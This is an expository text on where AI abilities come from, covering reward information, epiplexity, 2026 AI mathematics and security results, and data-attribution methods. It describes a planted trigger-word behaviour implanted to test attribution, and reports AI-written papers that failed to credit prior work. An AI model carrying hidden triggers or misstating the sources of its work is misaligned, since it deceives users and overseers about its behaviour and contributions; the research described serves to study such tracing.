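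Self-play saved some data when the researchers used it to prepare a model for ordinary pretraining. A model prepared this way needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for a model that started from random weights. But much of its advantage in accuracy had disappeared by the end of training, and these figures exclude the tokens used for self-play, which the researchers capped at 34 billion per run.

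### How much information a reward carries

A system that writes its own problems never runs out of them, but it still learns from scores. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, which reaches its limit of 1 bit only at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 the average is about 0.08 bits, because a success, though worth 6.6 bits, happens once in a hundred attempts, and each failure is worth only about 0.014 bits.

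A good proposer can therefore get more information from each attempt. Explorer-Zero's proposer earns a difficulty reward of 1 − |2p − 1|, which peaks at p = 0.5, where each score carries the most information. Absolute Zero's formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, where each score carries 0.54 bits. This is less efficient by that measure but not necessarily worse, since a rare success may contain a step the solver seldom takes.

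Partial credit raises the limit. With three subtasks, Explorer-Zero's solver can earn four different scores, which carry up to 2 bits. Partial credit also lets GRPO learn from a group in which every attempt fails, as long as the scores differ. If failed attempts are equally likely to complete none, one or two of the subtasks, all eight attempts in a group will score the same only about 0.05% of the time (3 × (1/3)⁸). With a pass-or-fail reward for the solver instead of a detailed one, OPT-Zero's average over six benchmarks fell from 81.6% to 68.0%, no better than with an untrained solver (69.1%).

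Even 2 bits is very little for an attempt that may take thousands of tokens. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that because of this inefficiency, progress through RL takes a lot of computing power. Charts from OpenAI's first reasoning models suggest that letting a model reason 100 times as long raises its score on AIME from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing power for RL raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much computing power for RL.

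Ord concluded in November 2025 that RL had delivered large gains cheaply because developers had started from a very low level of spending, and that further scaling would soon cost too much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Ord's estimate does rest largely on a few charts from one company. But if he is right that the cause is how little information each score carries, self-written problems would not remove it, because they only increase the number of attempts. The proposer also adds computation, since the solver must attempt each task several times to measure its difficulty.

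Self-play pretraining avoids this limit by training on the outputs themselves. When Absolute Zero's solver predicts a program's output, the interpreter produces the whole output, but the reward depends only on whether the prediction matched, whereas Cowsik and colleagues' learner is corrected at every byte. A byte can carry up to 8 bits, so a 4,000-byte output can carry up to 32,000 bits. Random bytes would reach that maximum, but the learner would learn nothing from them, so the number of bits alone does not determine how much it learns.

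### How computation can add ability

In Shannon's theory of information, which these calculations use, running a program on known data adds no information. If f is a fixed procedure, then H(f(X)) ≤ H(X), meaning that the output is at least as predictable as the input. For example, a sudoku puzzle determines its solution, so the solution contains no further information for someone who has the puzzle, even though finding it can take an hour.

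Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that AlphaZero makes this a serious problem for the theory. The rules of a game and a training algorithm, both short, are enough to produce its superhuman network. Another standard measure, *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. It is also small for AlphaZero, even counting the random numbers used in training, if a short program generates them. By either measure, the network has learned almost nothing.

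Both theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the best move in any position from the rules and would gain nothing from a trained network. But the network is very useful to a player with limited time, because it stores the results of computation that the player could not repeat during a game.

Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to an observer with a limited budget of computation. The shortest description of some data for this observer consists of a model that predicts the data and a record of whatever the model fails to predict. The size of the model is the data's *epiplexity*, and the expected size of the record is its *time-bounded entropy*. A long row of identical bytes is low in both, because a tiny model predicts it completely. Random bytes have high entropy but low epiplexity, because no model helps to predict them. Text and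 program code have a lot of both.

A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a model on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the model's loss averages 5 bits per byte over a million bytes and ends at 3, the area is 2 million bits. On random bytes, the loss would stay near 8, so the area would be close to zero.

Unlike Shannon information, epiplexity can increase through computation. In the Game of Life simulation, for example, simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, producing patterns that travel across the grid and collide in regular ways. An observer who cannot simulate every square can still learn these patterns and use them to predict what happens next. The rules determine the patterns without listing them, and a model trained on the results may contain more structure than the program that generated them.

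High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task. Cowsik and colleagues tested whether the two are connected by training small new models on programs from different stages of their generator's development. Programs from later stages had higher epiplexity, and the models trained on them were better at predicting real text, audio and images. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not vary epiplexity on its own, so it does not show whether higher epiplexity caused the improvement.

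## Proofs and security skills in the frontier models of 2026

The largest commercial models have learned from both text and rewards, and only their developers can search the training data. In experiments on small models, researchers could show that a shortcut was new because they had written all of the training text. With a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, outsiders need another way to tell a discovered ability from a copied one. One option is to look for results that nobody had found before, since no training document could have contained them.

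Open problems in mathematics provide many such questions. If a model solves a problem that really was open, it cannot have copied the solution, though the new proof may still consist largely of published methods.

### Solutions that other people had already published

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps the standard online list of them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive posted that the company's model had solved ten of the problems listed as open. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, Bloom pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and the executive deleted his post.

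Finding a forgotten paper is useful to a mathematician, but it is retrieval. A problem can stay listed as "open" for years after someone solves it if the list's maintainer never hears of the solution, so the label is weak evidence that the training data contain no answer.

Another approach uses problems whose solutions only a few people know. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, consisted of ten research problems set by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of them had been open for years before the specialists solved them. Such a test rules out copying as long as the solutions have stayed out of the training data. However, experts still have to judge the attempts, because a research proof has no short final answer to match.

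### The unit-distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a much stronger result, a disproof of one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart, a question Erdős asked in 1946. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by changing the scale of the grid. He treated each point as a *Gaussian integer*, a number a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Its distance from zero is √(a² + b²). Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and the signs and order can vary, 16 Gaussian integers lie at distance √65 from zero. In a large grid, nearly every point therefore has 16 others at that distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1, which gives about 8n unit-distance pairs.

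The number 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, gives twice as many. Larger grids allow numbers with more prime factors of this kind, and the count rises to n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this was essentially the limit, and that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

OpenAI's model found arrangements that do. It replaced the Gaussian integers with numbers from larger systems called *number fields*. A field's *degree* is a measure of its complexity, and the field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2. In the fields the model chose, an ordinary prime number splits into more factors as the degree rises. Different combinations of these factors produce different numbers of length 1, and each such number gives many pairs of points at unit distance.

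Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. For a field of degree 2f, it produces at most B^f points with at least ½A^f unit distances, where A and B stay the same as f grows. A set of n points then has at least

½ n^(log A / log B)

unit distances. If A is greater than B, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. With A = 110 and B = 100, for example, it would be about 1.02. In the mathematicians' own worked example, the excess over 1 is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess disproves the conjecture. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since raised it to 0.014.

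Nine outside mathematicians signed this version, which is only a few pages long. Victor Wang, one of the nine, says checking might have gone less smoothly with a longer argument, because people may be less willing to work through the details.

### Published methods in an unexpected place

Many of the ideas behind the new result are older. Golod and Shafarevich showed in 1964 that suitable infinite sequences of fields exist. Ellenberg and Venkatesh used a similar counting argument in 2007, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna published a stronger form of the prime-splitting step in 2021. Other researchers had already used such sequences of fields to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. In this problem, the model let the degree grow without limit, which Alon and colleagues consider new.

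That step isn't obvious. Sawin explains that fixing any one field and letting the set of points grow gives only the bound Erdős already had. That calculation gives no reason to think a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

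Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the proof could have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time if somebody had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. Nobody had a reason to, since most people believed the conjecture. Her claim can't be tested now, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's written reasoning. Arul Shankar found that in most of it the model was looking for a counterexample, although the conjecture was widely believed to be true. The model moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the right one. RL may have encouraged this, because a reward for a correct answer does not depend on whether experts consider the approach promising. That is a guess, which could be tested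 by giving the same problem to the model as it was before RL.

Wood also points out that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. Colleagues assume that a human author who omits such work did not know it, but they can't assume this of a model that has probably trained on most of the literature. Wang thinks the written reasoning probably indicates that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. A full list of training documents would presumably include their papers, but it would not show that a model could use them to answer a question in geometry.

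### How many hints a proof would need

Timothy Gowers, who contributed to the same paper, suggests a way to measure how far a proof lies from existing knowledge. It uses the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t to reconstruct the proof, the difficulty is roughly 2k + t.

For the unit-distance problem, Gowers proposes that the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalise the best known construction. A third, which Sawin suggested, would be to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thinks these hints are fairly short in total. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distinct distances would have needed a much longer series of hints, because it used several surprising ideas.

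The first hint would carry one bit of information if proof and disproof seemed equally likely, but it carries more for someone who expects the conjecture to be true. An expert who gives a counterexample only a 5% chance gains −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits, from learning that one exists.

Gowers notes that an expert could also do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possible hints. Ten bits gives 1,024 possibilities, about the number of attempts that Yue and colleagues considered a realistic limit when they compared base models with their RL-trained versions. A model that can make that many attempts can therefore find proofs that need only short hints, even if it is no better than an expert at choosing which to try first. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible hints, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

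Gowers says he is speculating, and nobody has calculated these lengths. In May, he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could more easily imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. But he also bet that models would soon solve problems whose solutions are harder to explain that way.

### Ten results in August

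In August OpenAI released ten more results, from an internal version of the model it later called GPT-6 Astra. They included an improved limit on how tightly spheres can fit together in high dimensions, and a proof that non-sofic groups exist. (A group is a set of mathematical objects with a rule for combining them, and a sofic group is one that simpler groups can approximate in a particular way.) According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total.

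The model wrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. These checks are good evidence that the arguments are correct, but mathematicians had to read the proofs and compare them with earlier papers to find out where the ideas came from.

Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the proofs drew on earlier work. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, but OpenAI presented the argument as its own. Miller accused the company of plagiarism. The key step in the proof about groups combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

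OpenAI first announced that these problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but later corrected this. The failure to give credit does not make the theorems less new, but the announcement was a poor guide to how much the model had contributed, even though every proof was formally checked.

The cost is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of failures. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

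### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, all produced by an unreleased model, about 372 problems or families of problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. They report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%.

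Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, so in this respect the release goes beyond the result that had relieved Gowers. This low share does not show how many hints the proofs would have needed, since a general proof can also be a short combination of known methods.

One of the boldest claims concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. In its manuscript, OpenAI claims to prove that none has a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the New York Times that for a human author this "would be an instant Fields Medal" (republished in The Straits Times as *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'*, 2026). If the proof holds up, it can't have been copied from a published solution, because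 there was none.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of OpenAI's results came from one fixed procedure, but that the zeta result and a proof about the Hodge conjecture did not. The average of three hours therefore doesn't indicate how long those two took. People also edited the zeta manuscript to make it easier to read.

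OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover around 9% of them. The true success rate could be different, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some of these are partial. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company released no data on which problems the model failed to solve. A list of these failures would help show whether the model succeeds mainly where the necessary methods are already in print.

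### What a computer check leaves open

Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems. Hindustan Times earlier counted 127 of 372, or 34%. The figures may differ because OpenAI has since added formal proofs, as it said it would, or because the two sources counted differently.

A Lean proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the definitions, as long as the checking software works, but the conclusion may not be the theorem mathematicians wanted. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who left out "greater than 2" in Lean could disprove the formal statement at once, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements match the original problems.

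People have to check the remaining results by reading them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said that its own audit had found the problems and that it had published about half of the results without full verification. Leech and colleagues consider repairs of this kind normal in advanced mathematics.

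The unit-distance proof was a few pages long, but many of the October papers are more than 100. A senior mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one of them so hard to follow that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. When that report was published, mathematicians had not confirmed the major claims either.

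### Where the ideas came from

Some mathematicians recognised their own work in the manuscripts. Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the trick and two recent papers based on it appear in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. His account supports both sides of the question, because the tool came from the literature but Sauer had not thought of using it on those problems.

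OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI also published the prompts for those ten, but International Business Times, citing Scientific American, says that it published no prompts. The prompts matter because they can contain ideas. For example, a person who suggests looking at number fields has already given the model one of Gowers's hints.

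Unpublished work raises a similar problem. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours, plus 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Whoever is right, the lack of a published solution does not show that a model worked alone. An inventory of the model's sources would also have to cover prompts, shared files and any private data it received.

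### Finding security weaknesses

A newly discovered security weakness resembles a new theorem, because no document described it beforehand. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep data secret. Willison notes that the company spent $100,000 on tokens. It instructed the model to ignore easy findings and look for difficult ones.

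A model pretrained on the web has read a great deal about security, including textbook explanations of why cryptographic systems fail, public databases of known software flaws, and open-source projects' records of their repairs. Text contains fewer examples of persistence after failed attempts, because published reports, like textbook proofs, usually leave those attempts out. RL on long programming tasks gives a model practice in planning, checking and starting again, even if none of those tasks involves security.

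Greater reliability on each step can look like a new skill, as in Wang and colleagues' five-step example, and the effect is larger on longer tasks. If a task has 30 steps and one mistake ruins it, increasing the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises the overall success rate from about 4% to about 74%. RL could produce such an improvement without adding any knowledge of security, but further pretraining on security text could produce one that looks the same by making each step easier.

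This also limits what outsiders can learn from tests. On a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice, evaluators can count how many steps of an attack a model completes, but the count reflects both knowledge and persistence. To separate them, a researcher could give the base model the same tools and number of attempts, then train other versions without particular documents or RL tasks. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the training tasks, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

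A developer's statement that it had not trained a model to find vulnerabilities would not fully explain where the ability came from, because fixing ordinary bugs uses many of the same skills. Some of the model's persistence also came from Anthropic, which provided a budget that let the search continue and prompts that kept the model from stopping at easy findings.

Pretraining and RL may be hard to separate even for a developer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, questions in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models* whether they should count as separate stages. He says reasoning models are "rooted in a model that has learned through pre-training". He also believes there is significant evidence that models can discover new insights. These views are compatible because a new insight can depend on existing knowledge.

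### Reading and editing another model's weights

People have written far less about reading a neural network's weights than about mathematics or security. The weights have no obvious meaning to a human reader. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his collaborators claimed in a blog post that GPT-6 Astra could make sense of them.

According to Hindustan Times, Astra worked out from another model's weights alone that the model had been trained to play Pong, a simple video game. Astra also changed the weights of a small language model to fix a known bug, which raised that model's score on a popular mathematics test sixfold. It also wrote the weights for a model that can play Go, though the newspaper does not report how well that model plays. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games to arrive at its weights.

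Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, thinks the ability probably emerged only because Astra had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. If so, Astra may have learned the methods from text and applied them to new networks, much as the mathematics models applied published methods to new problems. The demonstrations do little to rule this out, because Astra could have read about the bug, which was already known, and the models it examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

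Barez's explanation is also unproven. Finding the earlier experiments in Astra's training data would show that it could have learned from them, but not that it needed them. A better test would use a type of network with no published analysis and a fault that the researchers had secretly introduced. If Astra repaired the fault, it could not be recalling a published repair, although it might still be using general methods from its training data. To find out whether it needed those methods, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without the published experiments.

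## Tracing a learned behaviour to the attempts that taught it

Retraining a frontier model without certain documents, to see whether a behaviour depends on them, is too expensive to do often. For skills learned through RL, developers can examine rollouts instead. Each rollout is a piece of text or a list of actions that a developer can save with its prompt and score. If researchers could identify the rollouts that taught a behaviour, a log of them might show where that behaviour came from, as a list of documents does for behaviour learned in pretraining.

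### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where comparing rollouts was enough to trace a learned behaviour. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. An optional personality called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

OpenAI then compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other rollouts for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for rollouts with those words. As mentions of goblins became more common in training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Developers reuse rollouts as fine-tuning text, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a later model that never had the Nerdy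 personality. A list of that model's fine-tuning text would include those mentions but not the reward that had made them common.

This search found a reward that encouraged the habit, though OpenAI did not report retraining a model without that reward to confirm that it was the cause. The search also relied on a specific word. A habit such as checking whether two sets of solutions overlap has no fixed wording, so finding the rollouts that taught it requires a different method.

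### Scoring examples by their gradients

*Data attribution* means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. The most direct test is to remove one example, train the model again and see what changes, but this takes a new training run for every example. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, a method that estimates the effect from a single run.

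It uses *gradients*. A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, showing how fast a loss would rise if that weight increased. Let ℓ be the training loss on an example z, and let f be a loss that measures the behaviour, such as −log p(a particular answer). TracIn's score for the example is

score(z) = Σ ηₜ × [∇f(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)],

where the sum covers the training steps t that used z, θₜ stands for the weights at that step, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves them. The dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results.

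Suppose a model has two weights and a learning rate of 0.1. If the gradient of the behaviour's loss is (2, −1) and the example's is (3, 1), their dot product is 6 − 1 = 5, and multiplying by the learning rate gives a score of 0.5 for that step. Training on the example changes the weights by −0.1 × (3, 1), which should lower the behaviour's loss by about 0.5 and so make the behaviour more likely. An example with a gradient of (−1, 2) scores −0.4, because training on it should raise the behaviour's loss by about 0.4.

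The score also depends on the size of the gradient. An example with a gradient of (30, 10) would score ten times as high as the first one, although the two gradients point in the same direction. Researchers can remove this effect by using the *cosine* of the angle between the gradients being compared, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

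TracIn is an approximation even for ordinary training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that its ideal form assumes training on one example at a time with the simplest kind of update, which would be far too slow in practice. Pruthi and colleagues save more computation by using only some layers of the network and a few copies of the model saved at different points in training.

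### What changes when the model writes its own data

Unlike a document, a rollout depends on everything the model has learned so far. If a lucky attempt in one round of RL teaches a model to check its answers, the model's later rollouts will contain more checking, and those will reinforce the habit. Removing the lucky attempt would therefore also change the training data that came after it.

GRPO's group scoring adds a smaller complication. If two of eight rollouts are correct, removing one of those two raises the other's advantage from about +1.73 to about +2.45, so the model learns more from it.

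Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid most of this by looking at one round at a time. They use PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of experience and training on it. The batch is fixed within a round, so they can apply TracIn to it much as they would to a set of documents. They measure how each record contributed to that round's update, but do not follow its effects into later rounds.

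In a simulated driving task, researchers traced how a program learned to slow down when it was close behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, whatever the traffic. Later, the most influential records mostly came from similar situations, with a car just ahead. Near the end of training, nearly all the influence scores were close to zero, and the rest were mostly noise.

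The method also found records that hindered learning. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, these records often credited a bad move or penalised a good one because the program's estimate of how well the game was going was inaccurate. When Hu and colleagues removed the most harmful records in each round, programs needed 20 to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Removing records at random made learning worse. The researchers acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a high score does not show how the finished model would have differed without that record.

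### Choosing rollouts for language models

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, applied a similar method to language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Before each update, they scored every rollout by comparing its gradient with the average gradient for a set of human-written solutions. They discarded rollouts with negative scores and gave more weight to those with higher scores. For the smallest model, 46.1% of attempts on GSM8K were correct, compared with 40.3% for ordinary PPO. The improvement over the other training methods was statistically significant in 36 of 45 comparisons.

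Shu and colleagues then examined the rollouts that the filter had removed. Among rollouts with correct answers, those with negative scores more often contained flawed logic, nonsense or skipped steps. GPT-4o labelled the rollouts, and its labels matched human labels on 93 of 100. The gradients therefore carried some information about reasoning quality, which a reward for the final answer would not capture.

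However, the filter can be useful without identifying causes. It measures whether a rollout pushes the model towards solutions like those people wrote, which gives training extra information from human text. It does not show which rollouts taught the model a particular method, especially one that the human solutions don't use.

A stricter test is to compare the scores with what happens when researchers remove data and retrain. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this over two rounds of PPO with simulated walking robots, letting the retrained programs collect new data in the second round. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing groups of records, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.06 on one robot and 0.14 on another for TracIn, and 0.19 and 0.22 for their own method, which follows a record's effect through later updates.

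Their method can also account for how a record changes the data the program collects later. This barely changed the correlation, which rose from 0.191 to 0.192 for one robot and stayed at 0.218 for the other. A model writing its own data may therefore be a less serious problem than it sounds, at least over two rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that the effect stays limited over longer runs, but only under certain assumptions, including a learning rate that shrinks over time. They expect it could dominate in other settings.

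Looking only at the short term can still be misleading. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some records seemed harmful after one round but proved beneficial several rounds later. Even the better method predicted the results of retraining poorly, with correlations of about 0.2.

### A planted word with a known cause

In these experiments, nobody knew in advance which records had caused the behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) therefore used a set of tests called BehaviorTrace to give a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a behaviour with a known cause. The model had to learn to write the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained another made-up word, "frobnitz".

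Nautiyal, an independent researcher, first fine-tuned the model on ten examples of the link between the two words. He then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus, roughly 1,400 to 1,500 out of 16,000.

He confirmed that such rollouts mattered by using an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus was available throughout training. He removed the rollouts that had received the bonus, retrained the model, and tested it on 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz". The share of responses with "QZXBT" fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs with different random seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change the share in any run.

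With 20 prompts, those drops amount to seven, three and six responses, so their exact sizes are uncertain. In the first run, the model still wrote "QZXBT" 65% of the time after the removal. The ten fine-tuning examples had already taught the model part of the link, which RL then strengthened. Even so, the rollouts with the bonus clearly had an effect that the random ones did not.

### Gradient size and the wrong kind of success

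Nautiyal then asked whether gradients could identify those rollouts in the main experiment. Each method picked as many rollouts as had received the bonus, and he counted how many of its picks were right.

| How the rollouts were picked | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Cosine with the behaviour's gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
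| At random from the whole run | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| At random from the first 200 steps | 47.5% | 47.6% | 44.3% |

TracIn was right more than four times as often as random picks from the whole run, but ranking by gradient size did about as well without using any information about "QZXBT". Someone who knew only when the bonus was available could have done better than both by picking at random from those steps.

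GRPO's scoring explains why gradient size worked. A group of four rollouts with equal rewards teaches the model nothing, but if one earns a bonus and the other three do not, the advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58, whether the bonus is 8 points or 80. The bonus thus let groups that would have contributed nothing change the weights. Gradients were large at the steps where this happened often, whatever the model was learning.

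This first test also could not distinguish between rollouts within a step. Nautiyal had recorded one gradient for each step, so all 16 rollouts in a step received the same score. Even perfect step scores would therefore have produced only 55 to 58% correct picks.

His logs stored only *hashes*, short codes computed from the text, so to look at single rollouts he had to generate new ones from a copy of the model saved at step 100. He then tested whether he could use the gradients to distinguish responses with "QZXBT" from responses without it.

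By then, 82 to 93% of the responses contained the word, so the few without it tended to be improbable for other reasons too. Ranking responses by their probability under the model separated the two groups at least as well as any gradient method. After correcting for probability, Nautiyal measured how often each method ranked a response with the word above one without it. Random ranking would score 0.5. The direction of the gradient scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, and its size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. Direction worked best in the second run and size in the other two. When he generated new responses from the second run's model, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

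These results give reason not to trust any single run, but they do not directly measure which attempts taught the model, because the new responses were never part of its training. A search for "QZXBT" would have sorted these responses perfectly, but a response can contain a word without having caused the model to learn it.

### The signal in a few tokens

One result that held in all three runs is that the target gradient has to come from the setting in which the behaviour occurs. Nautiyal compared the gradient for the tokens of "QZXBT" alone with a target gradient for the same word in the model's real responses, and the cosines were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. When he instead built the target by placing the word at the start of a reply, where the model rarely put it, the cosines were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11.

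This signal is hard to detect when the whole response is scored, because "QZXBT" makes up only a few of the tokens and the rest contribute gradients too. The same problem would arise with a model that learned to write "Wait" at the right moment in a 6,000-token solution. Scoring short stretches of a rollout might work better than scoring the whole rollout.

This is only a promising direction so far. Two gradients for the same word are likely to be somewhat similar anyway, and finding that similarity doesn't show that the method can rank thousands of rollouts by their effect. The experiment also used only one small model and one invented word. Other behaviours may be harder to trace. A tendency to flatter users, for example, could be spread over a whole response, with no particular tokens to examine.

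Better records would help, and keeping them may not slow training much. Nautiyal's *Traceprop* (2026) describes a way to save a compressed gradient for each example during fine-tuning. This added 2.6% to the training time of a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. But attribution again did no better than gradient size at detecting planted or mislabelled examples.

### Tracing reasoning to pretraining documents

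Researchers have also used attribution to study which documents influence a model's reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) gave two of Cohere's language models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, simple mathematics problems and factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain. They then scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on the models' answers.

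They used *influence functions*, which estimate what would happen if a developer retrained the model without a document. Up to a sign, the score is

∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z).

This is TracIn's match between gradients with a correction, H⁻¹. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the other documents keep the weights from moving far, so removing one document has less effect and the correction lowers its score. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

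For 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents included one with the answer. The figure was 30% for the larger model, which was asked some more obscure questions. On the mathematics problems, the top documents contained the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even though many of the intermediate results appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

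The documents that most influenced answers to mathematics questions mostly showed how to solve similar problems. Twenty questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). For all of them, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or equations for calculating a slope. One was a short JavaScript function that found the equation of a line. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. This pattern was mostly absent in control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

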